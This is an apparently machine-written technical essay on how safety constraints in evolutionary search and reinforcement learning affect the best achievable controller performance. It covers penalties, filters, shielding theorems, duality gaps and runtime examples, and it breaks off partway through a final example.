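# Do safety constraints during evolutionary search lower the best achievable performance?

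## Evolutionary search, safety checks and the meanings of lost performance

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods that repeatedly make altered copies of candidate solutions, score each candidate and keep the better ones. Engineers use it to design controllers, among other things. A controller is the set of rules, program or neural network that maps what a system observes to what it does. A car's controller, for example, turns sensor readings into steering and throttle. The score that the search maximises is called fitness. In reinforcement learning, a related family of methods in which a controller improves from the rewards it collects during trials, the same quantity is called return.

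Many controllers must also be safe. The car has to stay off the walls and the drone has to stay inside its room. A safety requirement removes some candidates, possibly including the fastest car. It may also remove mediocre candidates whose descendants would have been both fast and safe. Either removal can lower a run's final score, so an engineer cannot tell from a lower score alone which of them happened.

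### One generation of search

*Evolving controllers for simulated car racing* describes a simple evolutionary loop. One version of the controller is a small neural network with two outputs. The car drives forward if the first output exceeds 0.3 and reverses if it falls below −0.3; in between, the motor does nothing. The second output picks left, right or straight ahead in the same way. The algorithm holds 100 such networks. In each generation, it measures the fitness of every network and replaces the worse half with copies of the better half. It then mutates every network except the two best. A standard run lasts 100 generations, or about 10,000 evaluations. *Neuroevolution of Recurrent Architectures on Control Tasks* (2023) uses nearly the same loop on 19 simulated control tasks. It perturbs the weights, runs the controllers and duplicates the top half.

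Neither loop contains a safety check. Suppose the car must never touch a wall. Each generation then has four steps: vary the networks, evaluate them on the track, check each one for contact with the wall, and select the parents of the next generation using both results. The check may return a pass or fail, or an amount, such as the number of seconds the car spent touching the wall. The type of result affects how the algorithm can use a failure.

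### Where a safety check can act

The bluntest way to handle a failing candidate is to discard it, which the optimisation literature calls the death penalty. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) describes a form in which the algorithm keeps generating replacements until one passes, which takes a long time and can make the search stagnate. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, object that rejection makes no use of information from the failing candidates. For example, rejection does not distinguish a car that brushes the wall once from a car that drives straight into it.

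A penalty keeps a failing candidate in the population but lowers its score, typically from f to f − R·v, where v is the total violation and R is a weight that the designer chooses. *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* (2015) identifies choosing R as the usual difficulty. If R is too small, a failing candidate can outscore every passing one, and the search may return it as the winner. *A Lattice-based Method for Optimization in Continuous Spaces with Genetic Algorithms* (2024) documents this failure. Some designers increase R during the search, so that violations barely lower the score in early generations but lower it a great deal in late ones, as *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019) explains. Others avoid R altogether and compare candidates in pairs. Under the feasibility rules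 that *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) attributes to Deb, a passing candidate beats a failing one, the fitter of two passing candidates wins, and if both candidates fail, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Repair changes a failing candidate into a passing one. This is easy when the requirement is a limit on a single number. In *RDEx-CSOP*, Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace an out-of-range value with the midpoint between the limit it broke and the candidate's previous value. Nobody has a comparable method for editing the weights of a neural network that steers into walls, and *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) notes that repair can be as hard as the original problem. Repair can also bias the search toward whatever the repair procedure tends to produce.

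All of these treatments act on the whole candidate, whereas a safety filter acts on single actions while the controller is running. At each time step the controller proposes an action, and the filter lets it through if it is safe or substitutes another if it is not. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first makes a fixed number of small adjustments in search of a certified action close to the proposed one. If it finds none, it hands control to a backup controller. The network that proposed the action stays in the population with its flaws, and the search scores it together with the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) describe a problem called "chattering", in which a controller designed without the filter repeatedly proposes forbidden actions, the filter stops each one, and the vehicle jerks back and forth.

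Finally, the safety check can wait until the search is over. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) combines a check after the search with one inside the loop. The search evolves a small network on a limited list of scenarios and penalises failures only on those, since it never runs the others. A verification step then samples scenarios at random from the full range. If the sampling finds a failure, the authors add that scenario to the list and restart the optimisation, because a candidate can pass every test on a finite list and still be unsafe.

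### Safe results and safe trials

Requiring the final controller to be safe is different from requiring the search to be safe. In a simulator, a car may hit the wall ten thousand times before the search finds a network that never hits it, but on a real track each collision does damage. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that this problem remains even with a correct fitness function, because a robot may have to break a vase before the penalty for breaking vases affects it. He adds that a mutation of a safe controller is not guaranteed to be safe, so a robot that walks well may fall after a small random change to its weights.

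*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) defines a safety budget as the number of unsafe evaluations a run may make before it has to stop. The budget is zero or a small integer where a bad trial destroys equipment or harms a patient. With a budget of zero, the algorithm must use earlier trials to predict whether a candidate is safe before evaluating it. The method in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) does this by estimating how steeply the safety measurement can change between candidates, and it tries to avoid candidates too far from a known safe one.

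Such caution doesn't change the best safe controller, but it can shrink the reachable set, the candidates a search can find given its starting point, variation operators and budget. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) shows this effect on a real quadrotor, though its method is not evolutionary. The algorithm tuned the flight controller by widening a region of settings it could certify as safe, and it stopped where further widening would have broken the constraint. Without the constraint, it explored a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe setting.

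### Four scores and three losses

Four scores help distinguish the ways a safety requirement can reduce performance. Each is a candidate's true average fitness, which excludes luck in a single trial.

- F is the best score of any candidate, safe or unsafe.
- S is the best score of any candidate that is truly safe.
- C is the best score of any candidate that passes the safety check.
- B is the best score among the passing candidates that the search actually found.

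The total shortfall then splits into three parts:

F − B = (F − S) + (S − C) + (C − B)

The three terms add up to F − B because S and C cancel. The split is useful because each term has a different cause and remedy. F − S is the optimum loss, which depends only on the task and on what counts as safe, so improving the algorithm will not reduce it. S − C is the false-rejection loss, which occurs when a check rejects good safe candidates. A more accurate check reduces it. C − B is the search loss, which may be reduced by more evaluations, better mutations or a different treatment of failing candidates.

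*Embedding Push and Pull Search in the Framework of Differential Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways forbidden regions can affect a search. They may cover the best candidate, in which case, in these terms, F exceeds S. Or they may lie between the starting point and the best candidate without covering it. F then equals S and the optimum loss is zero, but a search that cannot cross the forbidden regions may still end with a large search loss.

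In an invented example for the racing car, the fastest possible network scores 100 but clips a barrier on one bend. The fastest truly safe network scores 92. The check requires a wide margin from every wall, so the best network that passes scores 88. The search finds one that scores 81. The total loss of 19 points consists of 8 points of optimum loss, 4 of false-rejection loss and 7 of search loss.

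The optimum loss and the search loss can never be negative, because the safe candidates are a part of all candidates and the candidates found are a part of those that pass. The middle term, S − C, can be negative because the check may pass unsafe networks. Suppose the check tries only ten starting positions and passes a network that scores 96 but crashes from an eleventh. Then C is 96 and S − C is −4. If the search now finds a network that scores 90, the total loss falls from 19 to 10, and the safety constraint seems to lower performance less. But some or all of that improvement may come from accepting a network that drives the car into walls. A small measured loss therefore means little until someone has tested the winning network more severely than the check did.

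When a filter is used, C is the best score that any controller achieves with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, and proves that with such a filter C is no lower than S.

### Why F is usually unknown

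F is the score of the best possible controller, which an experimenter usually cannot identify because a network's weights can take endlessly many values and a run samples perhaps ten thousand of them. F is known only for artificial test functions with a formula for the maximum. Kim and colleagues use two of these, with maximum values of 0 and, in two dimensions, about 78.3, so they can calculate how far a run's best score falls below F. Their definition of safety also guarantees that the optimum loss is zero, because a candidate is unsafe only when its own score falls below a threshold. The highest peak is therefore always safe, and F equals S.

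For controllers, experimenters put a substitute in F's place. They run the same search without the constraint and record U, the best score it finds. The comparison they report is between U and B, and it obeys a different rule:

U − B = (F − B) − (F − U)

The last bracket is the free search's shortfall. If it exceeds the constrained search's three losses combined, B is higher than U. In the car example, a free search that got stuck at 78 would lose to the constrained search's 81, even though F would still be 100. The constrained winner is itself one of the candidates, so the free search would have missed something better. F cannot be below S, whatever any experiment finds, so when a constrained search wins, the reason is how the two searches moved through the candidates.

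Oh and colleagues report a result of this sort. One of their tasks rewards a simulated car for circling fast inside a square wall. Training behind a filter that simulates a few steps ahead gave a clearly higher return than ordinary training, even though both had levelled off, so a flat learning curve is poor evidence that U is near F. The filtered training also levelled off in far fewer steps. Oh and colleagues suggest that this was because the filter blocked unsafe moves before they happened, so more of the experience was useful to learn from. That would explain the speed but not the higher final return. The experiment compares two ways of discouraging crashes, because ordinary training also penalised them in effect by ending the episode at the first violation, which forfeited all later reward.

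Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues offer a cleaner hint in experiments with a simulated drone. Controllers trained without regard for the constraints earned an average return of 222.1. Adding a small penalty for violations during training raised the average return on the same unrestricted task to 229.0. The spread within each group was larger than this difference, and the penalised controllers still broke the constraints when they flew without a filter. Even so, training without the penalty had probably not found the best unrestricted controller.

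### Four arms at equal budget

A comparison of U and B combines every loss with the free search's own failures. Running four versions of the search with the same starting candidates, mutations and budget separates many of these effects.

- The free arm ignores safety and reports U.
- The end-check arm runs the same free search and applies the check afterwards, to everything the search evaluated. It reports the best candidate that passes.
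- The constant-check arm applies the full check in every generation and reports B.
- The tightening arm starts with a loose check and makes it strict before the run ends.

The gap between the free arm's score and the end-check arm's score shows how much of the free search's score came from candidates that the check excludes. This is usually the closest an experiment gets to measuring F − C, the sum of the optimum loss and the false-rejection loss. If the free search has reached F, the gap is an upper limit on that sum, because the end-check arm can't score above C. If the free winner passes the check, the gap is zero and the constraint has not lowered this search's score.

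The end-check and constant-check arms use the same check, so F, S and C are identical for both, and any gap between them is a difference in search loss. Guiding the search by the check from the start helped if the constant-check arm performs better, and hindered if the end-check arm does. The constant-check and tightening arms also share the same final standard, and the gap between them isolates the part of search loss caused by blocking unsafe intermediates on the way to a safe result.

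*REFINE* (2026) gives a concrete reason to expect such blocking. Its search evolves written strategies for sorting security alerts, and a strategy passes only if it catches every real threat. One that catches 87.5% may be a single rule away from passing, yet strict ranking discards it along with far worse ones. The paper attributes this to ranking by constraint violation, which is odd because Deb's rules prefer the smaller violation of two failing strategies. The criticism fits a check that records only pass or fail and, more loosely, any rule that ranks every passing strategy above every near miss.

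Tao and colleagues show how an algorithm can tighten the tolerance. It sorts the current candidates by violation and sets the tolerance so that about 80% of them count as passing at first. That share falls to 20% halfway through the budget and to about 3% after four fifths of it, when the tolerance drops to zero. The algorithm ranks candidates within the tolerance by fitness alone and places the rest below them, ordered by violation. The push-and-pull method goes further and ignores the constraints completely in its first stage.

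Comparing any two arms cannot isolate the performance lost to false rejections. To measure that loss, an experimenter needs a second, more accurate check to find out how many rejected candidates were safe and whether any accepted ones were unsafe. An "equal budget" also needs a careful definition, because rejected candidates use up the budget like any others if the check requires a full simulation, but may use almost none of it if the check is a quick calculation.

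The drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues closely resemble three of the four arms, but use reinforcement learning instead of evolution and a filter instead of rejection. The drone had to trace a figure of eight in five seconds, for a maximum return of 250. The permitted positions stopped 5% short of the full figure, so no safe drone could follow the path exactly and some optimum loss was certain. Controllers trained without the filter averaged 222.1 without it and 200.2 when it was added after training. Controllers trained with the filter averaged 214.1 with it in place and 31.2 when it was removed.

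Adding the filter after training lowered performance by 21.9 points, and training with it recovered 13.9 of them. The remaining 8 points combine optimum loss, the filter's excess caution and any differences between the two searches, and they are smaller than the spread within each arm, which was about 14 to 17 points. The filtered training also penalised the size of each correction and began every episode from a certified safe state, so the recovery cannot be credited to the filter alone. Each filtered training step took about five times as long as an unfiltered one. The controllers trained without the filter broke the constraints in 82.8% of training steps, which is acceptable in a simulator. On hardware where no violations are allowed, only the constant-check arm could run, and only if the check acted before each trial.

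## Proofs about the best score a safe controller can have

Experiments can rarely measure the optimum loss, F − S, but some facts about it follow from the definitions alone. Theorems from reinforcement learning also show how a safety filter or a penalty affects the best achievable score.

### Why a requirement cannot raise the maximum

If a best candidate and a best safe candidate both exist, with scores F and S respectively, then S ≤ F because the safe candidates are a subset of all candidates. Tightening the safety requirement cannot raise S, because every candidate that meets the stricter version also meets the looser one.

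The loss is zero exactly when at least one of the best candidates is safe. If a candidate with score F is safe, then S is at least F, and S cannot be higher than F, so the two are equal. Conversely, if S equals F, the best safe candidate scores F and is therefore one of the best candidates overall. The loss is still zero if all the other best candidates are unsafe.

The assumption that the optima exist matters only in edge cases. If every speed below 15 m/s is safe but 15 m/s itself is not, safe speeds can get arbitrarily close to 15 m/s. The loss is then effectively zero, even though the best candidate is unsafe.

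This argument holds for any score, any kind of controller and any definition of safety, so it doesn't show how large the loss is.

### What one more metre is worth

Suppose an engineer scores a vehicle on its speed. The vehicle has a top speed of 15 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and must always be able to stop within 10 m. From speed v it needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop, so the fastest safe speed is √(2·5·10) = 10 m/s. The best score without the constraint, F, is 15 m/s, the best safe score, S, is 10 m/s, and the optimum loss is 5 m/s.

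The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best permitted score rises as the constraint loosens. With a permitted stopping distance of d metres, S is √(10d), which at d = 10 rises by 0.5 m/s per metre. Increasing d from 10 to 11 m raises S to √110, or about 10.49 m/s, and the next metre adds slightly less. At 22.5 m the vehicle can stop from its top speed, so beyond that distance more room doesn't help and the multiplier is zero.

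The multiplier also determines how heavy the penalty must be. Suppose the search subtracts R points for every metre by which the stopping distance exceeds 10 m. With R = 0.4, the winning vehicle drives at 12.5 m/s, needs 15.6 m to stop and scores 10.25 after the penalty, more than the 10 points the fastest safe vehicle scores. When R is 0.5 or more, no speed above 10 m/s scores better than 10 m/s. The smallest adequate R in this example equals the multiplier. Designers find R hard to choose because they would need to know how the best safe score responds to the constraint before they had found that score.

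Now suppose the safety check assumes weaker brakes, which decelerate at only 4 m/s². It rejects any controller that drives faster than √(2·4·10) = 8.94 m/s, and the search finds a controller that drives at 8.5 m/s.

| Step | Speeds (m/s) | Loss (m/s) | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum loss | 15 to 10 | 5 | Better brakes or a longer permitted distance |
| False-rejection loss | 10 to 8.94 | 1.06 | An accurate measurement of the brakes |
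| Search loss | 8.94 to 8.5 | 0.44 | More or better search |
| Total | 15 to 8.5 | 6.5 | |

A perfect search algorithm would recover less than a tenth of the total here.

### States from which safety can last

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and a bad one may not cause a failure until later. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s with a wall 10 m ahead has not crashed yet, but it needs 22.5 m to stop. Oh and colleagues build their theory of safety filters around such states.

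The proofs start from a Markov decision process. In this model, a controller observes a state, picks an action and collects a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A safety-critical Markov decision process adds a set of failure states. The task is to maximise the expected return while keeping the probability of ever entering a failure state at exactly zero.

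The proofs center on the largest set of states inside which some controller can stay forever without failing, which Oh and colleagues call Ω*. For the vehicle and the wall, Ω* contains the combinations of speed v and distance d with v² ≤ 10d. They prove that no fixed controller that starts outside Ω* is guaranteed to avoid failure. An action is safe in a state if every possible next state lies in Ω*, and a controller is safe if it takes only safe actions.

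In a state s of Ω*, a perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a), which is a itself if a is safe and some other, safe action if not. The filtered process is the original task with φ built into it. The learning algorithm proposes actions and sees their results, and it needs no information about the filter. Oh and colleagues then prove three claims:

- **Safe learning.** Whatever controllers the algorithm tries during training, the system never leaves Ω*.
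- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary processes of this kind, with bounded rewards and fixed rules, also converges on the filtered process.
- **Optimality.** If a controller comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then the controller and filter together are safe and come within ε of the best return of any safe controller.

The third claim holds because the filtered and safety-critical processes maximize over the same safe actions. In the filtered process, the best value of a state s is the maximum, over all proposals a, of the reward for φ(s, a) plus the discounted value of what follows. The filter φ never returns an unsafe action, and it returns every safe action when the controller proposes it, so the maximum is over exactly the safe actions. The best value in the safety-critical process is a maximum over the same actions, so the best values in both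 processes satisfy the same equation. Discounting guarantees that this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values agree in every state of Ω*.

The theorem compares the filtered controller with the best safe controller, not the best unrestricted one. It shows that a perfect filter eliminates S − C, the false-rejection loss, but it does not address F − S. The abstract's claim that the perceived trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent" could easily seem to cover both losses. In the braking example, a perfect filter lets the vehicle reach 10 m/s, which is still 5 m/s below its top speed.

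Similar results existed before that of Oh and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first of its kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proved that its "shield", a filter computed from a simplified finite model, blocks an action only when the model cannot rule out a later violation. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, went further for processes with finitely many states and known safety dynamics, where failure is allowed with a probability of up to p. Their shield gives each state a remaining risk allowance, which the controller divides among the possible next states, and they prove that the best controller inside the shield is the best safe controller. The result can fall further below that optimum if the shield uses a loose upper estimate of the unavoidable risk. The main addition by Oh and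 colleagues is the extension to continuous states through Ω*.

### The car experiments

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes, and that every episode starts inside Ω*. Such a filter is hard to find. Oh and colleagues report that the standard exact calculation doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, and their simulated cars have 40 or 72 dimensions of sensor readings. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe, along with a fallback controller that tries to avoid failure, and built two approximate filters.

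The value-based filter overrides a proposed action when the network's safety estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and allows the action only if the car nearly stops without a violation. A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so a successful simulation guarantees that the car can remain safe after the action. This filter is valid but not perfect, because it rejects a safe action whenever the fallback controller fails to find a safe way to stop.

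Oh and colleagues tested the filters on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated tasks with safety rules. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed target inside a square wall and must not touch four pillars. Circle is the fast-circling task described earlier. They ran each method with five random seeds and compared the filtered versions with two baselines. The first was standard soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that the filtered versions also used. The second was Constrained Policy Optimization, which maximises return under a limit on expected cost.

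Training with the rollout filter produced no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. Both filters achieved final returns that matched or exceeded the baselines. On Goal, the two filters had almost the same return, and Constrained Policy Optimization matched them only when it ran well past the common budget. On Circle, the rollout filter had a higher return than ordinary training, the value-based filter, and Constrained Policy Optimization.

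The results directly support the claim of safe learning, but they support the optimality claim less strongly because nobody knows S for these tasks. They also don't show how much the safety constraints lower the best achievable performance, because the "standard" baseline ended each episode at the first violation and so was not an unconstrained search.

Some details also favour the filters. Oh and colleagues chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best returns and fewest violations. They trained the safety controller for 2 million steps before the task training, which lasted 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, and the count of zero violations covers only the task training. They describe model capacity as identical across methods, but their appendix lists layers of 64 neurons for Constrained Policy Optimization and 256 for the other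 controllers.

### Which claims carry over to evolution

The equality of the two optima depends only on the task and the filter, so it holds whether the search uses gradients, mutation or random guessing. Trials are also guaranteed to be safe with any of these methods, because the filter acts on every action regardless of where the controller came from.

The theorem covers all possible controllers, but an evolutionary run may search only networks of one fixed size. Every safe network of that size behaves the same with or without the filter, so C is at least S. C can be higher, because a network and a filter together may produce safe behaviour that no network of that size produces alone.

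The convergence proof, by contrast, only preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already has without the filter. It covers algorithms such as tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for every state and action, provided that their usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold under the filter. A run that evolves 100 small networks for 100 generations has no such guarantee to preserve. Any proof that an evolutionary algorithm finds the maximum of every bounded fitness function also covers filtered fitness, because filtered fitness is bounded too.

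A filter can also give different controllers the same fitness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions share the same nearest safe action, so they earn the same reward however far from safe they were. They call this action aliasing. In evolution, a mutation that moves a network's proposed action from very unsafe to nearly safe may then leave its fitness unchanged, so selection would not favor it.

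The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. With a perfect filter and no limit on the class of controllers, this penalty leaves the best score at S. The best safe controller needs no corrections, so it incurs no penalty and still scores S. The filter makes every other controller act safely, so none can score above S even before the penalty is subtracted. This guarantee doesn't hold for small networks, because the best combination of network and filter may rely on corrections.

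*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside the controller and holds it fixed only during each controller update. The filtered task therefore changes between updates, and the convergence claim no longer applies to the whole run. The equality of optima still holds for the final filter if that filter is perfect. Both points also apply to an evolutionary search that tightens its check from generation to generation.

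The theorem needs extending if fitness comes from contests between controllers, since each one's score then depends on its opponent. *Turning Safety into Competence* proves a counterpart for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players train behind perfect filters and reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by switching strategies alone, their filtered strategies are also an equilibrium of the original game among safe strategies. This holds for much the same reason as the theorem, because any safe switch that would help a player in the original game was also available under the filter. The guarantee requires the same filters at deployment.

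### Over-cautious filters and whole-candidate rejection

If a filter blocks some safe actions, the comparison of sets no longer holds. The filtered controller has fewer actions to choose from than the best safe controller, so C may fall below S. This happens only if the blocked actions would have improved the score, so blocking a safe but useless detour does not lower C.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, put a limit on the damage. During training, their method hands control to a backup controller whenever a proposal looks too risky, and the learner experiences each intervention as the end of the episode with a penalty. The final controller runs without the filter. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that its return falls short of any chosen comparison controller's by at most

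2P/(1 − γ) + ε

P is the probability that the comparison controller would trigger an intervention, and ε is the amount by which the learning algorithm misses the best result in its modified task. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If P is 1%, the bound is 2 points plus ε. If P is 50%, the bound reaches 100, which makes it useless.

The comparison controller need not be safe. If it is the best unrestricted one, the formula bounds all of F − B, including the optimum loss that Oh and colleagues leave aside. However, the set-up gives no reward after a failure, so a controller has little to gain from crashing. In a task that rewards a car for clipping a barrier, the best unrestricted controller would trigger the filter often, and the bound would be of little use.

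If whole candidates are rejected and the check is exact, the best candidate that passes is the best safe one, so C equals S and rejection adds nothing to the loss at the optimum. But trials are no longer guaranteed to be safe unless the check can judge a candidate before running it. Rejection also gives no credit for partial merit. A network that drives perfectly except at one bend scores nothing under rejection, though it would score well with a filter that corrects its driving there.

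An overly cautious safety check can also lower the best score more under rejection than under filtering. Suppose a vehicle's route has ten stretches that take equal time, the check wrongly assumes weak brakes on one of them, and each controller can hold only a single speed. A filter slows the 10 m/s controller to 8.94 m/s on that stretch, so it averages 9.89 m/s. Rejection discards that controller, and the best one that passes drives at 8.94 m/s everywhere. Rejection loses more here because it accepts or discards a whole controller, and no controller can slow down for just one stretch. If controllers could set a speed for each stretch, rejection would also permit an average of 9.89 m/s.

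### When a penalty can replace a limit

A constrained Markov decision process asks for less than Oh and colleagues do. It maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost, such as the average number of collisions, under a limit. Many algorithms for it replace the limit with a price. They choose a multiplier λ and maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

We write d(λ) for the best achievable value of this expression. It is never lower than S, because the best safe controller's cost is within the limit, so the expression is at least S for that controller. When λ = 0, the constraint has no effect and d(0) = F, which again gives S ≤ F. Raising λ from zero may bring d(λ) closer to S. The distance that remains at the best λ is the duality gap.

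Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one controller meets the limits with room to spare. The proof uses the fact that, for any two controllers, some randomised controller has exactly the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. The best score, plotted against the limit, therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so each equal loosening of the limit raises the best score by no more than the one before. A standard result in optimisation then implies that the gap is zero.

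An invented example shows how randomising between controllers can raise the best permitted score. Controller A scores 10 at cost 0, M scores 13 at cost 1, and B scores 20 at cost 2. The cost limit is 1, so M is the best permitted choice. But no penalty λ per unit of cost makes M the best of the three, because M beats A only if λ is below 3 and beats B only if λ is above 7. The lowest value of d(λ) is 15, so the duality gap is 2. A controller that tosses a fair coin between A and B at the start of each run closes the gap, since it averages 15 points at an average cost of 1, although half of its runs have twice the permitted cost.

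Evolution usually returns one network, and if that network is deterministic, a search that penalizes all cost may never select M. Penalizing only the cost above the limit avoids this problem, since M then has the highest penalized score when the penalty weight is above 7.

A zero duality gap does not mean a zero optimum loss. In the braking example the gap is zero, since a price of 0.5 per metre gives d = 10 = S, and the optimum loss is still 5. The theorem does yield an upper limit on that loss, however. At the best λ, d equals S, and the best unrestricted controller is one of the options in the maximisation, so

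F − S ≤ λ × (cost of the best unrestricted controller − limit)

The 15 m/s vehicle exceeds the permitted stopping distance by 12.5 m. With a multiplier of 0.5, the constraint therefore lowers the best achievable score by at most 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.25. The loss is guaranteed to be small when the multiplier is small and the violation is modest.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero gap that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary ones, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. This is true for an ideal solver, but Paternain and colleagues' convergence result assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the true maximum for every λ it tries. Small networks add a further error, which is larger the less closely they can approximate arbitrary controllers. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that common networks,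 which output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, can't represent every randomised controller.

The test used a grid world with two bridges. The short route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the best route was computed exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With one approximate learning step per λ, the gap shrank more slowly and would settle only near zero. With a very coarse controller, which treated large blocks of the grid as a single state, the agent failed to learn a successful route.

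The gap can also be positive when the engineer doesn't know exactly how the system behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the controller must meet its limit in the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and falls to zero when the range narrows to a single value. An engineer who requires safe stopping for every plausible brake strength therefore can't assume that a correctly weighted penalty will reproduce the best safe score.

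The theorem of Paternain and colleagues also does not cover the strictest requirement, in which the permitted expected number of crashes is zero. The theorem assumes that some controller can stay below the limit, which is impossible here because the number of crashes cannot be negative. It therefore does not apply to the never-fail tasks of Oh and colleagues.

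## Proofs about which safe controllers the search can reach

A search can miss an excellent safe controller because no series of mutations within its budget leads there. The theorems about the best safe score compare sets of candidates and don't account for the steps from one candidate to the next. Runtime theory is about how many of those steps a search needs, so it is relevant to the search loss. In the examples below, the search loss equals S − B because the safety checks make no mistakes.

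Theorists usually replace the controller with a string of n bits, each of which could stand for one on-off setting. Their standard algorithm is the (1+1) EA, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child. It copies its current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the current string with the copy unless the copy scores worse.

### In principle and within a budget

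With this mutation, any string can turn into any other in a single step. If two 100-bit strings differ in d places, the chance of this is 0.01^d × 0.99^(100−d), which is never zero. A search that runs forever will therefore find the best safe string, however many others the check rejects. But the chance can be as low as 1 in 10^200, so this guarantee has no practical value.

A mutation that always flips exactly one bit gives no such guarantee. If the search rejects unsafe strings, it can get from one safe string to another only along a chain of safe strings, each one bit away from the last. Since the (1+1) EA never accepts a worse score, fitness must not fall along the chain either. Whether a safe set is connected therefore depends on the mutation. The same is true of neural network weights. Gaussian noise can in principle jump any distance, but noise limited to 0.1 per weight cannot cross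 a forbidden range 0.2 wide in any weight.

Tauritz (2024), in *EC Lecture Notes*, writes that when designers discard unsafe candidates, the widest unsafe stretch sets a minimum mutation rate for reaching the best candidate, and designers typically don't know this minimum. Under bitwise mutation, the search can in principle reach the best candidate at any rate above zero, but the rate still determines whether it can do so in a practical amount of time.

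### A forbidden band below the best string

Suppose the fitness of a 100-bit string is its number of ones, and the safety check forbids every string with 51 to 54 ones. The string of 100 ones is safe, so F and S are both 100 and the optimum loss is zero.

Suppose the search has reached a string with 50 ones. Under rejection, the child has to jump past the whole band to at least 55 ones, and the smallest mutation that does this flips five of the 50 zeros and nothing else. There are 2,118,760 ways to pick the five zeros, each with probability 0.01^5 × 0.99^95. The chance per trial is therefore about 0.00008, which gives an expected wait of about 12,000 trials. Including all other mutations that produce at least 55 ones reduces the wait to about 10,900 trials.

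A search that may keep forbidden strings along the way can cross in five single-bit steps. The first has a probability of 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about 18%, and the five together take about 28 trials. The difference grows very quickly with the width of the band:

| Forbidden numbers of ones | Zeros to flip at once | Expected trials under rejection | Expected trials in single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
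| 51 | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| 51 to 52 | 3 | 135 | 17 |
| 51 to 54 | 5 | 12,000 | 28 |
| 51 to 59 | 10 | 24 billion | 60 |

For comparison, the climb from 55 to 100 ones takes at most about 1,200 trials on average. A run that reaches the edge of the four-wide band has a 40% chance of still being there 10,000 trials later, which is about the budget of a standard racing-car run. If it is still there, its search loss is 50 points. About a quarter of the random strings that pass the check already have 55 ones or more, so runs that start from them never have to cross the band.

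A higher mutation rate helps the search cross. If each bit flips with probability 5% instead of 1%, the five-zero jump takes about 200 trials. But at that rate the search often flips bits that are already correct, so fixing the last wrong bit takes about 3,200 trials instead of 270.

A penalty can behave like either treatment, depending on its weight. Suppose every forbidden string loses R points. If R is below 1, each step through the band still raises the penalised score, and the search crosses in about 28 trials as before. If R is above 4, no forbidden string scores as much as 50, and the search gets stuck, as it does under rejection. Zhou and He prove more generally, in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems*, that a suitable penalty coefficient can make comparing two candidates by penalised score equivalent to always preferring the feasible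 one or to always preferring the fitter one.

In the braking example, an unsafe controller won when the penalty weight was too small. That cannot happen here if the search runs to the end, because the best string is safe and every forbidden string scores less than 100 even before the penalty. A designer can therefore use a small weight when the optimum loss is zero, but nobody knows in advance whether it is.

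### A forbidden slope to a poor peak

A different landscape reverses the result. A string with 50 or more ones again scores its number of ones, but a string with 40 to 49 ones scores its number of zeros, and a string with fewer than 40 ones scores nothing. Fitness therefore rises in both directions from 50 ones, reaching 100 at 100 ones and 60 at 40 ones. The safety check forbids every string with fewer than 50 ones.

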